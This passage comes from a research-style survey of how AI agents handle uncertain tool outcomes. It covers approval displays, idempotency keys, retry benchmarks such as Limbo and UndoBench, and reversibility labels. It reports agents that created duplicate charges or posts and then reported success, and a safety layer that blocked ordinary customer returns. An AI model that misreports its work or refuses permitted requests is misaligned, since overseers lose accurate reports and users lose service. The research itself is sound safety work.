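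The information shown in an approval request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided on 960 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent has earlier copied raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary name, and now asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

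| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a log to a statement of the consequence, may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the estimate ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions both with and without the statement. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in ordinary use, which tends to make reviewers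 less alert.

Even with the best display, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, so a company shouldn't rely on approval alone. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate, which traced where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instruction or that it could not assess. In 120 attacks on each of two small open models, the gate cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest leaving clear cases to the gate and sending people only the uncertain ones, with a note of what evidence is missing.

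*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), as summarised by Salerno and colleagues, tested rules that users wrote in advance. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or using an automatic reviewer. They had set most rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them when each action came up, and they then approved most of the overreach.

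For the renewal, a request that reads "Charge card $1,200?" gives the employee no reason to refuse. Showing the customer's cancellation from last week next to the charge would give them one, but software that has the cancellation on record could block the charge without asking. A person is more useful when the record is ambiguous, for example if the customer wrote "I might not continue next year".

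The facts can also change while a request waits for approval. If a manager receives the request on Friday afternoon and approves it on Monday, the customer could cancel over the weekend. The software should repeat the cancellation check after the approval, immediately before it releases the charge.

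## Retrying and undoing when the outcome is unknown

When the renewal agent's request to charge $1,200 times out, the request may never have arrived, the provider's confirmation may have got lost (a lost acknowledgement), or the charge may still go through later (a late commit). The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases, and any simple response is wrong in at least one of them:

| What happened | If the agent charges again | If the agent tries a refund | If the agent does nothing |
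| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The request never arrived | One charge | Nothing to refund | No charge |
| The charge went through | Two charges | The charge is refunded | One charge |
| The request is still in progress | Two charges, once the original goes through | The refund finds no charge, and the charge appears later | One charge, after a delay |

The refund column matters when the software abandons the renewal and tries to undo it. If a saga rolls back after a timeout, it is unclear whether its compensations should include the refund.

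Looking up the customer's recent charges helps only partly. If the $1,200 is listed, the charge went through. If it isn't, the request may have been lost or may still be in progress. For the renewal to go ahead, the agent has to charge again if the request was lost, but doing so while the request is still in progress could charge the customer twice.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a paid-until date to 31 December 2027 is idempotent, but adding a year to the date is not. Charging a card isn't either, but a provider can make a charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key. This is a unique string, usually random, that the client sends with a request and sends again with every retry of it. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe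 how a server should respond:

- If the key is new, it processes the request normally.
- If it has already completed a request with that key, it returns a response consistent with the first one and does not act again.
- If the original request is still in progress, it returns a conflict error.
- If the key arrives with different contents, such as another amount, it rejects the request.

With a key, the agent can resend the $1,200 charge request in all three cases from the table and still end up with one charge. The software should save the key before sending the first request, so that it can reuse the key after a crash.

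Stripe, Adyen, PayPal, Square and many other payment companies accept idempotency keys. But Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't rely on a key unless the server is already known to support it. A service that ignores keys may silently treat the retry as a new request.

Even when a service honours idempotency keys, the way it handles a repeated key affects whether an agent's retry can succeed. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the response to the first request once execution has begun, and returns that response to every retry with the same key, even if it was a server error. Retrying a payment this way avoids charging the customer twice, but the payment may never go through. In version 2, a retry completes failed or partly failed work when possible.

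Keys also expire. In version 1 of Stripe's API, keys can be removed once they are at least 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a removed key counts as new. If the renewal charge times out at 5 pm on Friday and an employee approves a retry at 9 am on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the customer may pay twice. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) states more generally that the longest possible delay between two attempts must not exceed the time the provider keeps the key. The paper notes that the draft standard lets each server set this time and doesn't specify how clients can check that their retries fall within it.

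When the service records the key also matters. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that checks for a used key when a request arrives but records the key only when the write commits:

1. The original charge arrives, passes the check and waits in a queue.
2. The agent times out and retries with the same key. The service has no record of the key yet, so it accepts the retry and charges the card.
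3. The original charge leaves the queue and commits without another check.

The customer has paid twice even though the agent did everything right. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the idempotency key in the same step that accepts the request.

An idempotency key works only at the service that recorded it. If the agent switches to another payment provider after a timeout, that provider has no record of the first attempt. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes software that switches suppliers only after a definite failure. If the outcome is unknown, the software instead records which supplier to check with. This reduces availability somewhat if the first supplier had done nothing.

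### Keeping the same key

The retry must carry the original key, which is easy for ordinary software and less so when a language model writes the request. One solution is to calculate the key from the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

*k* = hash(agent, action type, contents, time period),

where a hash function turns its inputs into a short string, and the same inputs always give the same string. If the software crashes, it can calculate the same key again. But a retry that falls in the next time period gets a different key, and so does one in which the model has reworded the description of the charge. Leaving out the time period causes the opposite problem, because two purchases that are meant to be separate but have identical details would share a key, and the service would carry out only one.

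*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports that a study called Rubicon found that models used new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries, and proposed that the software running the agent should control each action's identity. In the renewal, the software could create one random key when the agent first requests the charge, store it with the task, and substitute it for any other key the model supplies on a retry.

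### Why checking is not enough

If a service doesn't accept keys, an agent can check for the effect and retry only if it is missing. Li proves that this can't guarantee exactly one execution when a request may take effect arbitrarily late.

Consider a charge that times out at time *t₀*, and let λ be the delay before a completed charge shows up in lookups. Suppose that whenever the original request never executes, the agent is certain to complete the task within time *T*. Then it will charge twice whenever the original request takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout. The proof compares two situations:

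1. If the original request never executes, the agent can complete the task only by sending the charge again, which it does by *t₀* + *T*.
2. Now suppose the original request does execute, but only at *t₀* + δ, where δ > *T* + λ. Up to the moment the agent charges again, every lookup returns exactly what it would have returned if the request had never executed.
3. The agent has the same information in both situations, so it charges again in both.
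4. The original charge then goes through as well.

For example, if an agent always finishes within 10 minutes and lookups lag by 2 minutes, it may retry a charge that timed out, only for the original to go through 15 minutes after the timeout and create a duplicate. A more capable model would have the same problem, because nothing it could look up in time would show whether the original charge had failed or was only delayed.

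The proof leaves some options open. If the provider guarantees that every request finishes or fails within a time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The agent can also ask a person instead of completing the task itself, which gives up the assumption that it always finishes.

Li's other proposition shows how a key makes retrying safe when the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If the agent resends the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, the request takes effect exactly once, whether the original never ran, succeeded, is late, stopped halfway or arrived twice. The shared key prevents more than one copy from taking effect, and the agent keeps trying until it knows that one has. This guarantee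 depends on the first attempt having carried the key, the key not having expired, and an acknowledgement eventually arriving.

### How often agents duplicate a write

Li's benchmark, Limbo, simulates services with different rules. For instance, billing accepts keys but email doesn't, and some lookups lag by two or three minutes. One of the twelve kinds of task is upgrading a subscription, which requires one charge, one database update and one email. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and three production harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent): GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. A simpler harness served as a reference. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once.

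The six frontier models handled an ordinary lost acknowledgement very well, but not faults that a lookup couldn't reveal in time:

| Fault | What the agent received | What had happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The write had succeeded | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | Server error | The write had succeeded | 8% |
| Late commit | Timeout | The write took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
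| Redelivery | Success | The network had delivered the request twice | 74% |

Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement and 47% of those with a misleading error. For faults that an immediate lookup can resolve, the choice of model accounted for about half of the variation explained in Li's analysis. For late commits and redelivery, the service's rules accounted for 81% of the explained variation and the model for 8%.

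In one late-commit episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn announcement, but the request timed out. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, published it again and reported success. The first announcement appeared too, ninety seconds after the original attempt. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra asked a simulated on-call operator, and the announcement appeared once.

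Agents that waited often counted the documented lookup delay from the error, but the delay starts only when the write commits, and they couldn't know when that would be. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request created a duplicate.

Frontier models duplicated writes more often with an unreliable lookup than with no lookup at all. When a service gave them no way to check whether a write had gone through, they asked the operator in 87% of the relevant episodes and duplicated the write in 13%. When they had an unreliable lookup, they relied on its result and duplicated the write in about 30%.

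The agents also showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. (The difference is small enough to be chance.)

Agents would probably do worse in ordinary use than in these tests, which instructed them to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits.

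In 80% of the episodes in which agents created a duplicate, they reported success and left the report's field for uncertain outcomes empty. A company can find double charges by comparing its own list of intended charges with the provider's records.

### Retries that the model never sees

Many software libraries repeat a failed request automatically. Li measured exactly-once success, which requires every intended effect to happen once, with no damage to unrelated records. When Li added automatic retries, it fell from 72% to 50%. The library had repeated the write before the model could check whether the first attempt had succeeded.

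Li also tested a guard, software that looked up the outcome before allowing a repeated write and attached keys where a service accepted them. The guard raised the success rate of the weakest of four models from 59% to 76%. But it made GPT-6 Sol less careful with late commits. The guard notified the model that it would check before any retry, and the model then asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%. The guard couldn't detect a request in progress either, so late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

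The production harnesses made little difference. In the tests without added safeguards, each produced duplicates in 27–30% of episodes, compared with 26% for the simple harness.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li then changed the services so that every write that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. The four models in this test attached keys in 98% of the faulted episodes without any added software, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 attempts, repeating a late request with its original key never produced a duplicate. The remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

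Li also tested software that waited for a set time before checking and retrying. In one set of tests, late requests always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay varied from 40 seconds to 2 hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average episode, varying delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added safeguard | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
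| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 92% or less (91%) | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys on every write, plus the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting is better when the delay has a short, known limit. With the varying delay, even an hour was too short in 18% of cases, and keys gave better results in about a minute. The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, and real services may be faster or slower. But if the delay has no upper limit, some requests will arrive after the wait has ended.

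### UndoBench and the limits of client-side keys

An agent can attach an idempotency key to every request, but the key prevents duplicate actions only if the service checks it. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues measured how this affects agents' ability to recover from faults. They ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that couldn't do a task from those that couldn't recover. Their main measure, conditional recovery, counts only tasks that the agent completed in the normal run.

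The main study used 12 workflows and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The write had always succeeded before the confirmation got lost. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs (2,406 of 2,880), but recovered in only 1,124 of those 2,406 cases when the fault occurred:

1,124 / 2,406 ≈ 46.7%

This average covers three recovery methods. Conditional recovery was 42.8% with automatic retries and 53.5% when the software also attached a key to every write. (The third method was the stripped-down log described earlier.)

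The gain from keys was modest overall but varied sharply between services. Three of the 12 workflows used a service that honoured the keys. Among these, recovery rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. In three others, the action itself prevented duplicates, for example because a database can't create the same table twice. The remaining six services ignored the keys, and in five of them every retry created a duplicate. With so few workflows, the overall gain of 10.7 points could also be due to chance.

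Sah and colleagues later repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79.2% of the normal runs, but conditional recovery was 21.5% with automatic retries and 33.2% with keys. The researchers then made all 12 services honour keys, and recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates. The 21 remaining failures came from invalid model responses.

These results seem to conflict with Limbo, where frontier models almost never duplicated a write after a lost acknowledgement. Much of the difference probably comes from the automatic retries. UndoBench's software repeated a failed call up to three times, whereas Limbo's standard setup let the model decide whether to retry.

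The later tests also varied when the fault occurred. Four workflows allowed a comparison at all three points:

| Recovery method | Fault before the write | Fault halfway through | Fault after the write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Keys, where the service honours them | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

If a fault occurs before the write, the agent can retry safely because nothing has changed. If it occurs after the write, checking the current state first helps a great deal. A fault partway through is harder to handle because the agent has to repair a partly finished operation, and idempotency keys for individual calls do not do that. Checking worked in a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. It failed in a Git task because the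 interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the recovery software had no permitted way to remove it.

### Unjustified and harmful retries

Suppose the renewal agent's charge request times out. The agent sees no charge in an outdated list and charges again without an idempotency key. If the original request never arrived, the customer pays once and the final records look correct. The agent was still wrong to retry, because it had no evidence that ruled out charging the customer twice.

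Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score the decision separately from the result. A retry is justified in either of two situations: a valid key guarantees that repeating the request adds no new effect, or the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without an effect and can't commit later. In symbols, if *W* is the set of all situations consistent with what the agent knows, a retry *a* is justified when

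protected(*a*), or for every *w* in *W*: ended(*w*) and no effect(*w*).

The researchers gave a model a timeout and a lookup that found nothing and asked it to make one decision. They then replayed that decision in three situations: the original request had failed for good, was still in progress, or had succeeded but did not yet appear in the lookup. Retrying without key protection does no harm in the first situation but creates a duplicate in the other two.

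They also tested whether an irrelevant key could mislead a model. The instructions gave the original key and explained that only this key would prevent a duplicate. Some versions added a line with a useless key. With the label "Candidate recovery key" on the useless key, GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the useless one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. With the label "Alternative key string", Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models used the correct key every time.

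Replaying each of Luna's 40 decisions from the "Candidate recovery key" version in three situations gave 120 outcomes. In 41 of these, the recovery was completed with exactly one effect, but 11 of the 41 came from unjustified retries that happened to be harmless. The same 11 decisions produced 22 duplicates in the other two situations. A test that covered only the situation where the retry succeeded would have counted these 11 decisions as good.

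Counting only duplicates is also misleading, because an agent that never retries creates none. When the useless key was described differently, Luna made no unjustified retries but used the correct key in only 22 of 40 decisions. It left the other 18 unresolved, although it could have completed them safely.

The test covered four software tasks with one decision each, so it doesn't show how often agents choose the wrong key in longer tasks. It still gives developers a reason to keep old keys out of the model's context, or to let the software choose the key.

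### Undoing a charge that may not exist

If the company learns that the customer has canceled before it knows whether the charge went through, it no longer wants the charge. Retrying with the original key would settle whether the charge exists, but if the first attempt failed, the retry could charge the customer. The company would then have to refund the payment and might not get back the provider's $35.10 fee.

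It is safer to look up the charge first. If the charge is there, the company can refund it. If it isn't, the software should keep the case open and check again later, because a late charge could arrive after the refund attempt has failed. The refund can also time out, so it needs its own key unless the service already prevents a second refund of the same charge. Limbo's billing service rejects repeat refunds with an error.

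For bank transfers, *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) recommends that the bank find out whether an uncertain payment took effect before sending it again or releasing the money set aside for it. If the bank releases the money too early, the customer could spend it before the original payment goes through. The paper cites the procedure of FedNow, the US instant payment service, which allows a sender to send a payment again with its original message identifier if the sender asks about the payment and receives a reply that no matching payment exists.

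### Choosing what to do next

An agent facing an unknown outcome can check, wait, retry, compensate or hand the case to a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, treat recovery as a repeated choice among these five actions. Their software keeps a set *B* of every state that could still be true. After the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, the software updates the set:

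*B*′ = {*f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *B* and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o*}

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that action *a* produces from state *s*, and obs(*s*, *a*) is what the agent would then observe. The software keeps only the states that fit the observation. It blocks any action that would break a safety rule in even one remaining state, however unlikely.

Suppose the renewal charge has no key, and the provider guarantees that every request either finishes or fails within 10 minutes:

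| Step | What the software learns | States still possible | May the agent charge again? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The charge times out | Nothing | Lost, completed, in progress | No |
| An up-to-date lookup finds no charge | It hasn't completed yet | Lost, in progress | No |
| The 10 minutes pass, and another lookup finds no charge | It can no longer complete | Lost | Yes |

Meanwhile, the agent can do other work that doesn't depend on the charge. But if the task has a deadline, waiting leaves less time to finish it, and a planner has to weigh that delay against what another lookup might reveal.

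Zhu and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, running on a local computer. Both versions of the test gave the models the same evidence and blocked the same unsafe actions, but one also included a planner that recommended the next step. The models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 cases with the planner and 9 of 58 without it. A completion was certified only if the evidence showed that the task was complete and that no request still in progress could spoil the result.

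With the advice, the models also proposed fewer unsafe actions (123, down from 317) and made fewer false claims of completion (76, down from 218). The safety filter stopped the unsafe actions in both versions, so the extra completions came from models finding a permitted next step more often. All four cases with an expired key succeeded with the advice, and none did without it. But the advice made no overall difference in 11 of the 19 kinds of task.

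An elaborate planner may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. One of these methods followed fixed rules that favoured checking and waiting. The planner spent slightly less on simulated fees than that method but took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 0.13 seconds for the fixed rules. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from the fixed rules would have helped the language models just as much.

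The researchers also gave the planner a complete list of possible outcomes, including when delayed requests might take effect. A real company would rarely have such a list. If a list leaves out the real outcome, the planner can wrongly conclude that a retry is safe.

Sometimes the software can't determine whether an action took effect. In one of the simulated tasks, the intended effect had happened, but the service offered no way to look it up, so the software couldn't confirm it. When such a case is handed to a person, Zhu and colleagues recommend listing the requests already sent, the known effects, the outcomes that remain possible, the unfinished work and the permitted next actions. For the renewal, the employee would need to see the original key and its expiry time, and to know that the $1,200 charge is unconfirmed and the receipt has not been sent.

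## Classifying actions by reversibility

Recovery software needs actions classified as reversible or irreversible before an agent takes them. Atomix, for example, holds an email back only if a developer has labelled it irreversible, and in tests, wrong labels caused messages to be sent when they should have been held. Researchers have proposed several labelling schemes, but whether an action is reversible often depends on more than which tool the agent calls.

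### The planning definition

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Its researchers call an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state that preceded it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define this for a simple planning language in which a state *s* is the set of facts that are currently true. An action *a* can run only when its preconditions hold. It deletes some facts and adds others:

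*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *a*[*s*]. A sequence of actions π reverses *a* in *s* if π can run from *a*[*s*] and returns the system to *s*, so that π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*.

A reversal is uniform if the same sequence of actions works in every state under consideration. Suppose an action turns on a customer's email notifications. If they were off before, turning them off again restores the earlier state. If they were already on, the action changed nothing, and turning them off would leave the customer with the wrong setting. The action can be reversed in each case, but not uniformly, so undo software needs a record of the earlier setting.

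Reversibility also depends on the set of states considered. If the company's software turns notifications on only when they are off, the second case never arises, and turning them off is a uniform reversal. Faber and colleagues therefore explicitly include the set of states in their definition. An action can be reversible in every state that a particular task can reach but not in every possible state.

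Many actions have more than one possible outcome. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call such an action weakly reversible if every outcome leaves some chance of getting back, and strongly reversible if a recovery plan is sure to get back eventually. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, also count what the recovery costs. In their example, a shopping agent places an order for an item in its cart and then wants to return to the point where the item was in the cart:

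- If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart again. Each step costs 1, so the total is 3.
- If the order has shipped, returning the item costs 10, and the search and the adding bring the total to 12.

The item may sell out before the agent can add it, and the agent then has to search and try again. The lowest-cost recovery that covers both outcomes therefore has a cost of 12, but the worst case has no upper limit. Reversing the addition of an item to the cart has a cost of at most 1. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the worst-case cost is small and ask a person when it has no acceptable limit.

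### Learned estimates in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, have tried to have programs estimate reversibility for themselves. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises three approaches. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a program to return to its starting point as well as do its main task, so that it could estimate its chance of getting back. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained one to guess which of two observations had come first. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) had a program estimate the risk of getting into trouble and switch to a recovery behaviour when the risk was high.

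miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* describes a 2017 DeepMind test in which a program has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner is quicker but permanent, and the program should take the longer route that leaves the box movable. Later researchers changed the reward to penalise irreversible actions. The simplest penalties reached their maximum after the first such action, so they did not discourage a second.

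These methods need a lot of experience, which is easy to collect in a simulated puzzle. An agent with real tools can't send thousands of emails to learn that sending them is irreversible. Most schemes for language-model agents instead rely on labels that people write for each tool.

### Classes for agents' tools

Zhai, Li and Wang, who separated an agent's own state from the state of the world, sort actions into four classes. An "idempotent" action leaves the outside world unchanged, a reversible one has an exact inverse, a compensable one has an acceptable remedy, and an irreversible one has neither. (Their first label is confusing, because an action such as setting a date is idempotent in the usual sense and still changes the database.) For a task *T* with a set of available tools *A*, they define the reversibility ratio as

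ρ(*T*) = (number of idempotent and reversible tools in *A*) / (number of tools in *A*)

The renewal agent has four tools, and two of them, for the file and the database row, are reversible. The other two handle the charge and the receipt, so its ratio of reversible tools to all tools is 2/4 = 0.5. If the company adds ten lookup tools, the ratio rises to 12/14 ≈ 0.86, although the agent can still make the same mistaken charge. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent with ratio ρ will take at least (1 − ρ) × *n* hard-to-undo actions in *n* steps on average. That holds only if hard-to-undo tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its toolset. If the renewal agent with its original four tools makes 38 edits, one charge and one email, it takes 2 hard-to-undo actions in 40 steps, but the formula gives a minimum of 20.

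The classes are more useful for deciding how far to go back when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Zhai and colleagues' software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns the agent to the point just before it, and compensates where possible. In 1,008 simulated runs, the results were about as good as those from restarting the task, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The researchers supplied the label for every simulated tool, so the test didn't measure the effect of wrong labels.

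Mohammadi and colleagues separate two questions in Atomix: whether the software can undo an effect, and whether the effect can wait until commit. The answers are independent of each other, and the software needs both to choose a response:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Can it wait until commit? | What the software can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a local file | Yes | Yes | Keep a private copy until commit |
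| Reserve a flight | Yes, perhaps for a fee | No, if the agent needs to know that a seat is free | Reserve now and cancel if necessary |
| Email a receipt | No | Yes | Hold the message |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket at an expiring price | No | No | Ask a person first |

The location of an effect is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. Printing a page happens on the company's own premises, but the software can't take the ink off the paper.

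Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, and each comes with a suggested rule for the agent:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | No effect on outside state | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known action compensates at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
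| R4 | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without a person's authorisation |

The schemes disagree about the emailed receipt. Zhai and colleagues give a sent email as an example of a compensable action, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues count it as irreversible, as do Waghmare and Sufi. All of them would presumably treat a refundable charge as compensable. But *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* has only two classes, and it counts an effect as irreversible whenever the agent's software cannot on its own restore the earlier state. A refund needs the payment provider, so the charge is irreversible under this scheme, as is the email. A company that copies labels from one scheme into software built for another could therefore block every charge or let every email through.

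### The Model Context Protocol's hints

Developers who offer tools through the Model Context Protocol can attach four optional hints to each one. According to the official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, software should assume the worst when a hint is missing:

| Hint | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify anything | No |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
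| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

The software that runs an agent (the client) might skip the approval request for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one.

A client can't rely on hints from a server it doesn't trust, because a tool labelled read-only could still delete files. During the design discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. The designers compromised by making every label a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A company that runs its own servers can base approval rules on their hints. For tools from untrusted servers, the blog recommends controls that work even if the labels are false, such as blocking network access.

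Even an accurate "destructive" hint doesn't show whether an action is reversible. In the protocol, the opposite of destructive is additive. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer can truthfully label the tool non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the email. Overwriting a document is destructive, but easy to reverse if the service keeps old versions. Some documentation conflates destructive with irreversible. IBM, for example, describes the hint in its ContextForge software as a warning that a tool "may cause irreversible changes".

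Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the hints leave out. They drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools and found comparable hints for 481. They used a fixed rule to translate the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, other open-world tools became R4, and the remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The results differed from the draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools (24.5%). Because no combination of hints means "compensable", the rule misclassified all 13 compensable tools in this group.

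For 61 tools, the hints and the draft labels differed on whether the agent needed approval. An agent following the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it according to the draft labels, and asked for approval for 41 that didn't. Ten tools with a read-only hint had a draft label of irreversible. Some of these differences are probably mistakes in the draft labels, which the researchers wrote with AI assistance and did not have independently checked.

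### POLAR: scoring a way back

POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, returns to the planning definition. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It relies on hand-written rules for each tool. Each rule belongs to one of five tiers and has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that reflects its author's confidence.

| Tier | What the rule states | Score for the step | Example |
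| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* | Removing a tag that the agent added |
| 2 | The action can reverse itself while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| 3 | Another action compensates, with a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
| 4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Using a single-use certificate |
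| 5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

The check has four steps:

1. POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's completed tool calls.
2. It goes through the proposed actions from last to first and looks for a rule that reverses or compensates for each.
3. It scores each step and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
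4. It blocks the actions if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose the rule for the renewal's charge has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, to cover the provider's fee and the customer's inconvenience. The charge scores

0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72

and POLAR blocks it. The receipt scores 0. If the agent proposes a configuration edit that scores 1 together with the charge, the pair scores 0.72, and adding the receipt brings the score down to 0.

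The result depends heavily on what the rule's author counts as a loss. If the author counts only the provider's fee of $35.10, which is about 2.9% of $1,200, the charge scores 0.9 × 0.971 ≈ 0.87 and goes through.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step also hides losses that build up. One refund with a score of 0.81 passes, and so does a sequence of ten such refunds, although the company loses ten times as much. POLAR adds up the losses but uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

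Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and method. The table shows, to two decimal places, how much POLAR changed the average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
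| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The two strongest agents, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse in five of their six combinations. None of the six agents tested is a frontier model, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current agents would do. When the researchers matched runs of the same task, the 95% confidence interval for the change in reward was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in four others.

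POLAR's gains may not come from its search for ways to undo actions. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only the rules for exact inverses. The airline tasks had no such rules, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules. One likely reason is that a weak agent makes many wrong changes, and blocking nearly every change prevents most of those too.

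The losses in retail probably came from POLAR blocking actions customers had asked for. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods. A return may be hard to reverse, but it is an ordinary request. Kang and colleagues did not label the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the study doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Actions that are irreversible only together

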